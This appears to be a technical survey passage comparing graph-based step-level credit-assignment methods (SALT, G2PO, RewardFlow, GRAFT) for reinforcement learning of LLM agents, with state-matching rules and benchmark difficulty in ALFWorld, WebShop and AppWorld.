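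Merging the shared states turns the eleven steps into eight edges:

```
start   --search-->       results
results --open X-->       page X
page X  --select navy-->  X in navy  --buy--> success
page X  --select green--> X in green --buy--> failure
results --open Y-->       page Y     --buy--> failure
```

The mean reward is 1/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.47, so GRPO assigns an advantage of 1.41 to every step in run 1 and −0.71 to every step in runs 2 and 3. Opening X therefore gets 1.41 in run 1 and −0.71 in run 2, although it is the same click on the same page.

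*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) already compared actions taken from the same state. Its method, GiGPO, scores each action by the discounted reward that followed in the same run, compares that score with those of other actions from that state, and adds the result to the run's GRPO advantage. On page X, this comparison gives +1 for selecting navy and −1 for selecting green, which correctly identifies the mistake in run 2. But opening X from the results page still gets 1.41 in run 1 and −0.71 in run 2, as it does under GRPO, because GiGPO scores each action by the later reward in its own run, and only run 1 earned one.

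### Averaging the steps that runs share

Li and colleagues' method, SALT, starts from the GRPO advantages. When several runs take the same action from the same state and reach the same next state, SALT gives that step the average of those runs' advantages. Any other step keeps its original advantage. In the example, all three runs share the search, so it gets (1.41 − 0.71 − 0.71) / 3, or about 0. Two runs open X, so that step gets (1.41 − 0.71) / 2 = 0.35 in each.

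A step common to all runs can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. In one of the paper's ALFWorld excerpts, the agent goes to a stove burner while looking for a cup. This step occurred in both successful and failed runs, and SALT lowered its advantage from 1.007 to 0.008. In another excerpt, SALT raised the advantage of going to a countertop in a failed run from −1.854 to 0.138.

Yao, Fu and colleagues object that SALT makes little use of the graph. For each step, SALT only averages the advantages of the runs that contain it, so it can't correct a step that occurs in only one run. Li and colleagues leave such steps unchanged on purpose, because they think these are the steps that decide the outcome.

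The objection seems arithmetically right to me. For example, if the agent in run 1 had also opened the description of X and gone back without learning anything, those two clicks would occur in no other run, so each would keep an advantage of 1.41, the same as selecting navy.

It also fits a result from the SALT paper, in which plain GRPO did slightly better than SALT with only four runs per group, while SALT did better with eight or more.

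### Differences in average outcome

G2PO, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, first gives each state a value, the average outcome of the visits to it. Without discounting, the results page has a value of 1/3, because one of the three runs through it succeeded. Page X has a value of 1/2, X in navy 1, and X in green and page Y both 0. G2PO then scores an action by the change in value:

δ = V(next state) − V(current state)

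Opening X gets 1/2 − 1/3, or about 0.17, in both runs. Selecting navy gets +0.5, selecting green gets −0.5, and opening Y gets −0.33. In the experiments, the researchers also discounted the reward by a factor of 0.95 per step, so quicker successes counted for more.

Averaging makes the values less dependent on luck. If n independent runs pass through a state and their outcomes have variance σ², the variance of the average is σ²/n. In ALFWorld and WebShop, a state group contained about five visits on average.

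The full G2PO advantage has three parts: the run's GRPO advantage, a comparison with other actions from the same state, and a comparison of δ with the value changes across the whole graph. For opening X in run 2, these are −0.71, 0.71 and about 0.68. The total is positive, so training makes this useful click more likely even though the run failed.

Comparing actions across the whole graph matters when an agent recovers from a bad position. In an ALFWorld task to cool a bowl, the agent mistakenly put a cup in the microwave, then went to the fridge, which it needed for cooling. Going to the fridge scored 0.55 when compared only with other actions from the same state, but 2.1 when compared with all value changes in the graph.

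Wang and colleagues also measured the correlation between each part and the success rate after an action. It was 0.25 for the comparison across the graph and 0.03 for the GRPO advantage, so even the better signal is a rough guide to which actions matter.

### Distance to success

RewardFlow scores a state by the number of steps on the shortest observed path to success, regardless of how often runs succeeded from that state. A state d steps from success gets a potential of 0.9^d, and a state with no observed path to success gets 0. In the example, X in navy is one step from success, so its potential is 0.9. Page X has a potential of 0.81 and the results page 0.729, so opening X earns 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081. Selecting green on page X earns 0 − 0.81 = −0.81, because no run succeeded after selecting it.

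The table compares the scores for each step. The last two columns show the raw differences, before either method rescales them and adds the run's GRPO advantage.

| Step | GRPO | SALT | G2PO, change in value | RewardFlow, change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1.41 in run 1; −0.71 in runs 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Open X | 1.41 in run 1; −0.71 in run 2 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Select navy | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
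| Select green | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.50 | −0.81 |
| Open Y | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.33 | −0.73 |
| Buy X in navy | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Buy X in green, or Y | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

RewardFlow next compares the actions taken from the same state. On the results page, this gives 0.71 for opening X and −1.41 for opening Y, the same values as G2PO's comparison. The two methods can produce different values in larger graphs.

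### Where the methods go wrong

In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent goes straight from state A to state C in one run and then fails. In another run, it detours from A through B to C and then succeeds. The best plan combines the direct step from the first run with the ending of the second. GiGPO scores the detour higher because that run succeeded. RewardFlow scores the direct step higher, giving it 0.09 and the first step of the detour 0.

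G2PO's value differences also favour the detour at first. Only the successful run visited B, so B has a value of 1, while C has a value of 1/2. Going to B therefore earns +0.5, although B leads only to C. The method in *Back to the Definition*, called GRAFT, avoids this by calculating a state's value from the states that follow it:

V(s) = Σ_a p(a | s) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · γ · V(s′)

Here p(a | s) is the share of visits to s in which the agent chose action a, p(s′ | s, a) is the share of those actions that led to s′, and γ is a discount factor of 0.99. B now gets almost the same value as C, and the direct step scores slightly higher.

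Another weakness of RewardFlow's use of the shortest path is that it would overrate a state from which success depended on chance. If one run out of eight succeeds from a state, the state gets the same potential as if all eight had succeeded by an equally short path. This is reasonable in ALFWorld, where commands have fixed effects and the agent can learn to repeat the successful path. Success in ALFWorld was about the same with shortest paths (62.8%) as when Feng and colleagues averaged over the possible next states (62.5%). In the puzzle game Sokoban, shortest paths did much better, at 49.5% against 33.6%.

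The graph also contains only what the agent tried. After selecting green, a shopper can still select navy and buy the jacket, so X in green is two steps from success and should have a potential of 0.81. RewardFlow and G2PO both give it 0 because no run corrected the colour. More runs make such gaps less likely.

When the agent visited a state only once, there is no other action to compare with the one it took there. RewardFlow then sets the step-level advantage to 0 and relies on the run's outcome. G2PO can still use the change in value. GRAFT keeps the sign of the change, so the step counts as either good or bad. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, such states accounted for 11.9% of steps in WebShop and 8.1% in ALFWorld.

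If every run in a group fails, none of these methods can distinguish good steps from bad ones. All values and potentials are 0, so the only signal left comes from any penalties for invalid actions. If every run succeeds, GRPO and SALT have no difference in outcome to compare, but RewardFlow and GRAFT can still identify detours. In one ALFWorld group where every run succeeded in cleaning a cloth and putting it in a dresser, GRAFT gave a negative advantage to going to the dresser while the cloth was still dirty.

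### How much the graph methods improve on GRPO

The table shows success rates in percent for agents trained with GRPO and then with each graph method. All the agents use Qwen2.5 models, and the number after ± is the standard deviation.

| Method and model size | ALFWorld | WebShop | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT, 1.5B | 81.8 ± 2.1 → 85.2 ± 2.5 | 72.2 ± 4.1 → 74.7 ± 2.4 | |
| SALT, 7B | 72.5 ± 5.5 → 77.8 ± 1.7 | 72.4 ± 5.5 → 76.2 ± 3.4 | |
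| SALT, 32B | | | Test-normal: 61.5 ± 2.9 → 66.2 ± 2.5; test-challenge: 36.3 ± 0.2 → 36.8 ± 1.5 |
| G2PO, 1.5B | 72.8 ± 3.6 → 95.0 ± 0.8 | 56.8 ± 3.8 → 71.2 ± 2.6 | |
| G2PO, 7B | 77.6 ± 5.2 → 96.9 ± 1.3 | 66.1 ± 3.7 → 78.3 ± 0.6 | |
| G2PO, 14B | | | 24.8 → 27.6 |
| RewardFlow, 1.5B | 49.5 ± 3.0 → 62.8 ± 1.8 | 45.1 ± 0.5 → 66.4 ± 5.9 | |
| RewardFlow, 3B | 49.2 ± 3.6 → 75.5 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 4.0 → 62.7 ± 3.2 | |
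| RewardFlow, 7B | 70.6 ± 2.0 → 84.6 ± 4.5 | 65.1 ± 3.5 → 74.7 ± 3.0 | |

The standard deviations measure two different things. For SALT in ALFWorld and WebShop, they come from three separate training runs, so they include random variation between those runs. For SALT in AppWorld and for RewardFlow, the researchers trained once and repeated only the test, so the standard deviations don't include variation from training.

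SALT's four gains in ALFWorld and WebShop are between 2.5 and 5.3 percentage points, about as large as the variation between training runs. Because all four results improved, a real but modest effect is plausible. When Li and colleagues added SALT to RLOO, a method similar to GRPO, the 7B model gained 8.0 points in ALFWorld but lost 1.6 in WebShop.

G2PO's gains in ALFWorld and WebShop are much larger than the spread in scores, but GiGPO gets much of the same improvement without a graph. With the 1.5B model in ALFWorld, GiGPO reached 86.7%, which was 13.9 points above GRPO, while G2PO was 22.2 points above GRPO. With the 7B model in WebShop, G2PO led GiGPO by only 3.1 points, less than GiGPO's standard deviation of 3.8.

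Feng and colleagues isolated the graph's effect more directly, using the 3B model in ALFWorld. GiGPO succeeded on 75.2% of tasks. Adding RewardFlow's rules for matching states and removing invalid actions raised this to 78.6%, and RewardFlow reached 82.8%. The graph-based rewards account for a little over half of RewardFlow's gain over GiGPO, though each figure comes from a single training run.

The methods also can't be ranked by their gains, because the GRPO baselines differ so much. For the same 1.5B model in ALFWorld, GRPO scored 81.8%, 72.8% and 49.5% in the three papers. RewardFlow's main experiments allowed only 25 steps per run, half as many as the other two, which probably explains part of the gap. *Back to the Definition* reports 97.4% for GRAFT with this model, but it takes its baselines from earlier papers. Its SALT result for the 7B model is for SALT combined with RLOO, not GRPO.

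Step-level advantages work best when combined with run-level advantages. In an ALFWorld experiment with RewardFlow, the 3B model succeeded on 7.0% of tasks with step-level advantages alone, 59.4% with run-level advantages alone and 75.5% with both. When Yao, Fu and colleagues stopped rescaling GRAFT's advantages among actions from the same state, its success rate in ALFWorld fell from 96.1% to 71.3%, about the same as GRPO's.

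The evidence is weakest for AppWorld. SALT gained 4.7 points on test-normal but only 0.5 on test-challenge, or about two of the 417 tasks. (The 0.5 uses the GRPO baseline of 36.3% in the paper's table, which fits its results by difficulty level. The paper's text gives 30.1%.) SALT also raised the share of test-challenge scenarios in which the agent completed all three variants, from 17.0% to 20.9%. G2PO gained 2.8 points in AppWorld, without a reported spread. Its graphs also provided less information there, since a state group contained only 2.01 visits on average, compared with about five in the other two environments.

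## When do two moments in different runs count as the same state?

The simplest matching rule for building a state graph compares the text of the latest observation. Other rules compare the last few steps, a hand-written summary of the situation, or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

Any rule for matching states can make two kinds of error. A false merge joins moments that differ in a way that matters, such as holding a hot apple and holding a cold one. A missed merge treats equivalent moments as different, for instance because two programs printed the same contacts in different layouts. After a missed merge, a training method has fewer actions to compare and relies more on the outcome of the whole run. A false merge is usually worse, because it credits an action with outcomes from a different situation and can join parts of two runs into a path that no agent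 could follow.

According to Feng and colleagues, two moments can correctly be merged into one node if the same actions are valid in both, both have the same status (unfinished, success or failure), and each action can lead to the same set of next nodes. Researchers can't check this directly because eight runs show only a few of the possible actions, so they rely on text that probably reflects whether the condition holds.

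### Identical observations

In G2PO, Wang and colleagues merge two moments into one state if their observations are identical strings. They compare the page text in WebShop, the description of the agent's surroundings in ALFWorld, and the code's output or error message in AppWorld. The rule suits ALFWorld and WebShop because both produce the same text whenever the agent repeats an action in the same situation.

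The rule fails when the environment returns the same text in different situations. The clearest case is ALFWorld's "Nothing happens", which the agent receives after any failed command, regardless of its location or progress.

Suppose the task is to heat an egg and put it on a countertop, which takes six steps by the direct route. In one run, the agent heats the egg, gives an invalid command, reads "Nothing happens", then goes to a countertop and puts the egg down. In another run, its first command is invalid and it reads the same text. If these two moments share a node, that node is two steps from success, so the start appears to be three steps from success instead of six. With RewardFlow's factor of 0.9 per step, the invalid first command would receive a step-level reward of 0.9² − 0.9³ = 0.08. Going to the egg, which leaves five real steps, would receive a lower reward of 0.9⁵ − 0.9³ =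 −0.14.

Feng and colleagues remove failed commands from the ALFWorld graph before they look for paths. Without this filter, the success rate of their 3-billion-parameter agent fell from 75.5% to 60.2%. The filter matters most early in training. Failed commands produced 33.1% of the states in runs by an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, but 0.3% after 50 training steps. In WebShop, an invalid action can only add a loop from a page to itself, which doesn't change any distance to success.

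WebShop has a different problem if the page text doesn't mark the selected options. In the earlier example of three attempts to buy a navy jacket, page X would be a single node whether the agent had selected navy, green or nothing. Two of the four visits to this node belong to the successful run and two to a failed run, so its value would be 1/2. Selecting navy and selecting green would both score 0, because neither leads to a different node. "Buy" would score +0.5 in the successful run and −0.5 in the failed one, so the penalty for choosing the wrong colour would fall on the purchase rather than on selecting green. RewardFlow avoids this by adding the selected options to the page text.

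Exact matching treats the same state as different when its text varies in irrelevant ways. To test a looser rule, Wang and colleagues added irrelevant sentences, such as mentions of outside noise or electromagnetic interference, to every ALFWorld observation. They merged observations with a similarity score above 0.95 on SequenceMatcher, a text-comparison tool in Python's standard library. The agent succeeded on 95.3% of tasks, compared with 95.0% for exact matching on the original text. They didn't report results for exact matching on the noisy text, so the experiment doesn't show how much the looser rule helped.

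A threshold of 0.95 can also be too loose for ALFWorld's short sentences. SequenceMatcher doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the two texts. The text "You arrive at cabinet 1. The cabinet 1 is closed." has 49 characters, and the text for cabinet 2 differs in two of them. The score is 94/98, or about 0.96, so the rule would merge two different cabinets if the inserted sentences were the same. If the inserted sentences were long and different, the rule would separate two visits to the same cabinet. The high success rate suggests either that training works despite some of these errors or that they were rare.

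### Identical recent history

Li and colleagues define a state in SALT as the last h pairs of action and observation. Two runs share a step only if the states before and after it both match, which requires h + 1 identical pairs in a row. All their main experiments use h = 3, so four pairs in a row must be identical.

Li and colleagues tested values of h from 1 to 5 in ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-1.5B. SALT worked best with h = 2 or 3. With h = 1, it did worse than plain GRPO, which they attribute to false merges. With h = 5, it fell back to about the level of GRPO, because so few steps matched that most kept their original advantage.

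Comparing the last three pairs can still match different states or separate identical ones. If the agent heats an apple and then searches three cabinets, the last three pairs no longer include the heating, so the moment matches one in which the agent searched the same cabinets while holding a cold apple. Searching cabinet 1 and then cabinet 2 leaves the kitchen in the same condition as searching them in the opposite order, but the rule treats the moments as different for several steps because their histories differ.

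Missed merges may matter more in WebShop, where runs are short. The agent may search for "navy jacket" in one run and "jacket navy" in another, then open the same product, select the same colour and click "Buy" in both. The different queries stay in the three-pair history until the purchase, so the two runs never share a step. Li and colleagues didn't test other values of h in WebShop or AppWorld.

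Overlap also changes during training. In SALT's ALFWorld runs, the share of steps that merged rose for every value of h as the agent's behaviour became more predictable. In WebShop, Wang and colleagues found that the number of visits per state rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to the agent learning to skip unnecessary steps, which leaves fewer pages to match.

### Hand-written summaries

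A hand-written rule keeps the facts that matter and drops the rest of the history. For ALFWorld, Feng and colleagues add three facts to the observation: what the agent is carrying, whether it has heated, cooled or cleaned the object, and how many objects it has already placed in a two-object task. Two moments then count as different states if the apple is hot in one and cold in the other, but not if the agent only searched the cabinets in a different order.

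Removing this summary from RewardFlow lowered the 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 75.5% to 53.9%. That is below the 59.4% it reached without step-level advantages, which again suggests that matching states badly can be worse than not matching them. The comparison with 59.4% isn't firm, because training with run-level advantages alone is in effect plain GRPO, and the paper's GRPO agent scored 49.2%, about 10 points lower. The drop of more than 20 points from removing the summary is harder to explain by chance.

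Better matching also helps methods that don't build a graph. In the GiGPO comparison from the previous section, RewardFlow's summary and filter accounted for 3.4 points of its lead. The graph-based rewards accounted for the other 4.2 points, about five of the 128 test tasks. If a paper introduces a graph and a better matching rule together and doesn't test them separately, the effect of the rule may be mistaken for an effect of the graph.

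The summary and filter seem to matter more to RewardFlow than to GiGPO, though the two tests used different step limits and training lengths. One likely reason is that a false merge in GiGPO distorts the comparison at a single state, while in RewardFlow it can create a shortcut that changes the distance to success for every state leading to the shortcut.

To write a summary by hand, someone has to know in advance which facts matter. Feng and colleagues tested whether the language model GPT-5.6 could write the rule for ALFWorld as a program. The model used recorded runs and feedback on its merges, but did not have access to the hand-written rule or the rewards that rule produced. On 2,407 steps from other runs, the model's rule led to the same reward as the hand-written one 95.3% of the time, compared with 84.7% for no preprocessing. Most of these rewards are 0, so high agreement is easy to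 reach. The two rules agreed on 77.7% of the 511 steps where at least one of them gave a nonzero reward. The researchers didn't report training an agent with the model's rule.

The summary's contents depend on the graph's purpose. RewardFlow measures distance to success, which is the same whether or not the agent knows there is an egg on countertop 2. Ma and colleagues use their graph, GraphACM, to compare the agent's decisions, so what the agent has learned matters too. Their summary for WebShop therefore also includes the product pages and sections the agent has opened.

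Their ALFWorld summary includes the agent's location, the object it is holding, the admissible commands and a history of moved objects, but not the places it has searched. An agent that has found cabinet 1 empty can therefore share a node with one that hasn't looked there, although only the second has a reason to open it.

### Similar embeddings

If equal situations can produce differently worded texts, researchers can compare embeddings instead. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings u and v:

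cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity of two texts is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The matching rule merges the texts if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false merges but causes more missed merges.

When texts are matched by similarity rather than equality, two texts may both match a third without matching each other. Suppose the embeddings of texts A, B and C point at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and the threshold for a match is 0.8. A and B match with a similarity of 0.87, as do B and C, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.5. The researchers therefore need another rule for forming groups.

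Feng and colleagues use such a rule for tasks in which the agent answers questions with a search engine. They take the observations in order and put each one in the first group whose first member is similar enough, or in a new group if there is none. The groups therefore depend on the order. If B comes first in the example, A and C both join it. If A comes first, B joins A and C starts its own group.

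Varying the threshold between 0.80 and 1.00 made little difference in these search tasks, with average accuracy staying between 43.8% and 45.0%. At 1.00, only texts with practically identical embeddings match, and accuracy was 44.2%, compared with 44.3% at the default of 0.90. Merging differently worded results therefore seems to have added little in these tasks.

Embeddings also take time to compute. GEPO, a graph method, merges observations by their embeddings, and Wang and colleagues cite about 15% extra training time for it with eight runs per task. For their own method, G2PO, they measured about 0.4% with exact matching. Success rates in WebShop were almost the same, at 78.5% for GEPO and 78.3% for G2PO, but the methods also differ in how they score actions, so these results don't isolate the effect of how observations are matched.

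### Clustering

A clustering algorithm groups all the steps at once, so their order doesn't matter. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) clustered the steps from 50 runs of each task. They computed one embedding for each action and one for the observation that followed, then joined the two into a list of 6,144 numbers. They grouped these lists by cosine distance using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones. The researchers didn't have to choose the number of groups, but they required each group to contain at least five steps.

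HDBSCAN leaves isolated steps unassigned, and Gill and colleagues put them all into one outlier state. In a state graph, this would be a false merge much like the one caused by "Nothing happens", because the steps have nothing in common except being rare. Missed merges would also be frequent with the usual eight runs per task, since a state the agent reached only two or three times couldn't form a group. Each group also includes the action as well as its result, but a training method that compares different actions from the same state would need groups based on the situation before the action.

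Gill and colleagues built the groups for a different purpose, predicting whether a run would succeed. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. A simple classifier given only the groups a run had visited reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.92 on customer-service and function-calling tasks, and between 0.69 and 0.79 on medical diagnosis. Adding the order of up to five consecutive steps lowered the AUROC in seven of nine comparisons.

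The groups clearly preserve information about the outcome, but this doesn't show that each group is a single state. A group of unrelated error messages would also help predict failure. The researchers didn't test the method on ALFWorld, WebShop or AppWorld.

### Three rules for AppWorld

AppWorld makes matching harder because the agent writes its own programs and decides what they print. Li and colleagues use the embedding model BGE-M3 to represent the recent history and the current step, and treat two histories or two steps as equal if their cosine similarity is above 0.8. This can merge programs that do the same thing in different words, but also programs that look alike and do different things. For example, code for liking payment 4127 is almost identical to code for liking payment 4128, so their similarity is probably well above 0.8, even if only one of the payments involves a roommate.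 Li and colleagues didn't report results for other thresholds in AppWorld.

Li and colleagues write that building a meaningful graph in AppWorld requires embeddings or clustering. But Wang and colleagues built AppWorld graphs for G2PO by exact matching, and their trained agent did slightly better than one trained with GRPO. Exact matching is possible because they compare only the output of the code, so two different programs that print the same contact list lead to the same node. G2PO scores an action using the nodes before and after it, without checking whether two programs are the same action. SALT requires that check, and its histories also contain code. Identical histories would be rare in AppWorld, so the claim by Li and colleagues is reasonable for their own method.

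Exact matching finds much less overlap in AppWorld, where the reported average is 2.01 visits per state, against about five in ALFWorld and WebShop. Wang and colleagues counted an average of 155 states per task in the same AppWorld graphs. The two AppWorld figures don't quite fit together, because eight runs of at most 30 steps contain at most 240 observations, or about 1.5 per state. The reported average may be over steps, which would give more weight to states with many visits. All eight runs share one state, the opening task text, so most of the others must have only one or two visits.

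RewardFlow's ALFWorld graphs contained an average of 17.1 states after four runs of at most 25 steps each, and 28.8 after eight. Each additional run therefore added only about three new states on average.

Some of the overlap in AppWorld may also be false, since programs with different effects can all print "Done". And exact matching misses real overlap when two programs find the same data but only one adds a label such as "Roommates:" to the list.

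Ma and colleagues avoid both problems by ignoring the printed text. They use AppWorld's API specifications to classify each call as changing data or only reading it. The state is the sequence of successful calls that changed data, plus a record of the read calls that returned an answer. Code that likes two payments in a loop and code that likes them in separate statements therefore produce the same state, if the order is the same.

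Recording the order causes missed merges, because liking the same two payments in reverse order produces a different sequence but the same database. Reading an irrelevant note in only one of the runs also makes their states differ. False merges can come from Python variables, which the record leaves out. Suppose the agent reads the same payment feed in two runs, but saves the payments sent or received by a roommate in one and only those sent by a roommate in the other. The records are identical, but the next program would add likes to different payments in each run.

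None of these papers compares the three rules on the same AppWorld runs. We can't use the training gains to compare the rules either, because Li and colleagues used different models and step limits from Wang and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues didn't train an agent.

### Matching actions and predicting success

GraphACM also needs a rule for actions, because it measures how often the agent makes the same choice in the same state. Ma and colleagues run an agent ten times on a task and merge the runs into a graph. For each state v that at least two runs visited, they calculate the share of pairs of runs in which the agent chose the same action, S_v. A state that only one run visited gets 0. The consistency of the whole task is:

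S_G = Σ_v n_v S_v / (total number of actions in all runs)

Here n_v is the number of runs that visited v. In one ALFWorld task, to put a saltshaker on a cabinet, ten runs with 60 actions merged into 11 states. At the start, the agent looked around in five runs and went to countertop 1 in the other five. Both runs took the same action in 20 of the 45 pairs, so S_v is 0.44 for the starting state. All ten runs later reached countertop 2, and from there the agent always made the same choices.

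The researchers then tested whether S_G predicts whether at least half of a task's runs will succeed. The table shows the AUROC averaged over three models. It also includes two alternatives to S_G: asking the agent how confident it is, and comparing the arguments of actions at the same step number without matching states.

| Basis of the prediction | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
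| GraphACM, same action name and arguments | 0.930 | 0.831 | 0.673 |
| GraphACM, same action name only | 0.879 | 0.837 | 0.667 |
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.857 | 0.797 | 0.653 |
| Arguments at the same step number | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.637 |

Arguments matter most in ALFWorld. Between 41% and 60% of the steps there were "go to" commands, and without the destination, going to the fridge and going to a drawer count as the same choice. In AppWorld, the agents used between 173 and 227 different APIs, so the API's name alone gives a lot of information about the action. Comparing arguments made the prediction slightly worse there, perhaps because it separated calls that differed only in minor settings.

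The good result in ALFWorld may be largely due to run length. The formula counts each run at most once per state but divides by all of its actions, so repetition lowers the score. If the agent circles the same three closed cabinets until the 50-step limit in all ten runs, always making the same choice, S_v is 1 in all three states, but S_G is 3 × 10 / 500 = 0.06. Failed ALFWorld tasks took 46 to 48 steps on average, compared with 15 to 23 for successful ones. Run length alone might therefore predict success well, but Ma and colleagues didn't include it among their seven baselines.

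Consistency is a weaker sign of success in WebShop. Runs there are short and usually follow the same sequence of searching, opening a product, selecting options and buying. An agent can make the same wrong purchase ten times, and consistency was high on some tasks where every run failed.

### Matching rules by environment

The table covers the rules that researchers have used in the three environments.

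| Environment | Matching rule | Preprocessing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Identical observation (Wang and colleagues) | None | Merges unrelated moments after "Nothing happens" |
| ALFWorld | Identical last three pairs of action and observation (Li and colleagues) | None | Misses equal states that the agent reached by different routes |
| ALFWorld | Observation plus a summary of objects and progress (Feng and colleagues) | Track objects; remove failed commands | Merges different states if the summary omits a relevant fact |
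| WebShop | Identical page text (Wang and colleagues) | None | Merges different selections if the page doesn't mark them |
| WebShop | Identical last three pairs (Li and colleagues) | None | Misses equal pages after differently worded queries |
| WebShop | Page, selected options and opened pages (Ma and colleagues) | Record the agent's clicks | Separates equal selections after an irrelevant page view |
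| AppWorld | Identical output (Wang and colleagues) | None | Misses the same data in a different layout |
| AppWorld | Embeddings with similarity above 0.8 (Li and colleagues) | Compute embeddings of histories and steps | Merges code that differs only in a decisive detail |
| AppWorld | Record of data changes and answered read calls (Ma and colleagues) | Classify API calls | Merges states with different Python variables |

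## Which of the three is hardest, and for which agents?

General-purpose models that haven't been trained in any of the three environments tend to succeed least often in WebShop. Small models trained in one environment at a time can do very well in ALFWorld and WebShop, but most of them do much worse in AppWorld. Both groups usually succeed most often in ALFWorld.

### Five sources of difficulty

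| | ALFWorld | WebShop | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needed | About six commands by the direct route, plus the search | Four or five: search, open a product, select options, buy | Often dozens of API calls, which code can combine into fewer turns |
| Choices at each step | A few verbs and many object names, often with a list of valid commands | Any search query, otherwise the buttons on the page | Any Python program |
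| Text to read | A sentence or two | A page of sellers' text | Documentation and data, as much as the code prints |
| Knowledge needed | Where people keep household objects, and the game's commands | What shoppers and sellers mean by their words | Python, and how to learn an API from its documentation |
| Scoring | One goal condition | Every attribute and option, the price and the product type, with strict word matching | Every test, including tests for unwanted changes |

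The number of steps is the easiest of these to measure, but it predicts difficulty poorly. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) collects text games from five sources, including 12 ALFWorld tasks. The ALFWorld solutions were the shortest, averaging 5.8 commands, compared with 41.7 in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nevertheless scored higher in ScienceWorld (82.3) than in ALFWorld (75.0). Unlike ALFWorld, ScienceWorld gives partial credit and explains why a command failed. The tests date from early 2025 and 75.0 amounts to nine of twelve tasks, so the scores are weak evidence about today's agents, but they show how feedback and scoring can matter more than length.

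AppWorld tasks are longer than their turn counts suggest. According to *TabAgent* (2026), a test-challenge task averages 46.8 calls to 10.5 different APIs, and the longest takes 649 calls. *ProST*'s average of 9.8 API calls for AppWorld is therefore probably a count of different APIs, not of all calls.

Liu and colleagues found that a state in WebShop has about twice as many characters as one in ALFWorld. In AppWorld, the amount of text depends on what the agent prints and how much the harness lets it keep. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) limits the model's context to 12,288 tokens in WebShop and 16,384 in AppWorld. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) allows 65,536 in AppWorld, so two agents may have very different amounts of room for documentation and earlier results on the same task.

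AppWorld also requires the agent to learn during the run. The unfamiliar apps in test-challenge are Amazon and Gmail, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025). A language model can describe what both services do, but it still has to look up how their simulated APIs work.

### Three untrained models in the same harness

Ma and colleagues made the most direct comparison in October 2026, when they ran three models in all three environments. They used the 134 ALFWorld tasks in unseen rooms, the 168 tasks in AppWorld's test-normal split and the first 200 WebShop test requests. Each model attempted every task ten times, without hidden reasoning. The table shows the success rate and the average number of steps per run.

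| Model | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.5%, 21.7 steps | 63.3%, 28.4 steps | 42.4%, 10.5 steps |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.0%, 25.3 steps | 56.4%, 22.8 steps | 40.1%, 11.5 steps |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53.9%, 33.2 steps | 65.3%, 15.9 steps | 43.6%, 13.1 steps |

WebShop had the shortest runs and the lowest success rates for every model. One reason is that a WebShop agent can't undo a wrong purchase, whereas agents in the other two environments can often correct a mistake. Another is that the scoring program rejects some purchases that a person would accept.

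ALFWorld runs are long partly because an agent that can't find an object keeps searching until it reaches the 50-step limit. If every failed run lasted all 50 steps, successful runs averaged about 15 steps for Qwen3.8-27B and about 19 for GPT-5.4-mini. The average over all runs therefore depends on both how long the tasks take and how often the agent gets stuck.

The three models also rank differently in each environment. GPT-5.4-mini was last in ALFWorld, 27 percentage points behind Qwen3.8-27B, but first in AppWorld and WebShop. It also needed the fewest turns in AppWorld. It seems to be good at writing programs that do a lot at once, which doesn't help in ALFWorld, where each turn allows only one command.

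The AppWorld figures cover only test-normal, and test-challenge can be much harder. In results that Li and colleagues compiled, OpenAI's older model o1 completed 61.9% of test-normal but only 36.7% of test-challenge, a drop of about two-fifths. GPT-4o's success rate fell by a similar share. If the same happened to the three newer models, they would complete roughly 35% to 40% of test-challenge, making it about as hard for them as WebShop, or slightly harder.

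### Larger models and the WebShop step limit

Wang and colleagues tested three larger models without training them, and WebShop was again the harder environment. The limit in these WebShop runs was 15 steps, half the limit in the comparison above.

| Model | ALFWorld success | WebShop success | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.9% | 17.2% | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.1% | 18.0% | 31.6 |
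| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60.3% | 35.9% | 42.5 |

All three models scored surprisingly low on WebShop, below the 45.6 that a fixed rule scored in the original 2022 tests by buying the first search result without selecting any options. The rule scored that high because most purchases earn partial credit, so many of the models' runs probably ended without a purchase. The models in the October 2026 comparison averaged 10 to 13 steps, so a limit of 15 would have cut off some of their runs too. A model that compares products carefully can score lower than the fixed rule if it runs out of steps before buying anything.

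ALFWorld failures can have equally narrow causes. Qwen3.5-397B completed 96.6% of the "pick and place" tasks but none of the heating tasks. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters that completed 94.9% of the heating tasks. The much larger model could probably plan how to heat an egg, but it may have put the food inside the microwave, as a person would. The game's "heat" command works only while the agent is holding the food. A model would learn that rule in a few training runs.

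### What training changes

For small models, the order is different, and AppWorld comes last. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results with their own method, G2PO. They used a larger model for AppWorld because of its difficulty.

| Model | Environment | Prompted only | Prompted with ReAct | Trained with G2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 14.8% | 31.2% | 96.9% |
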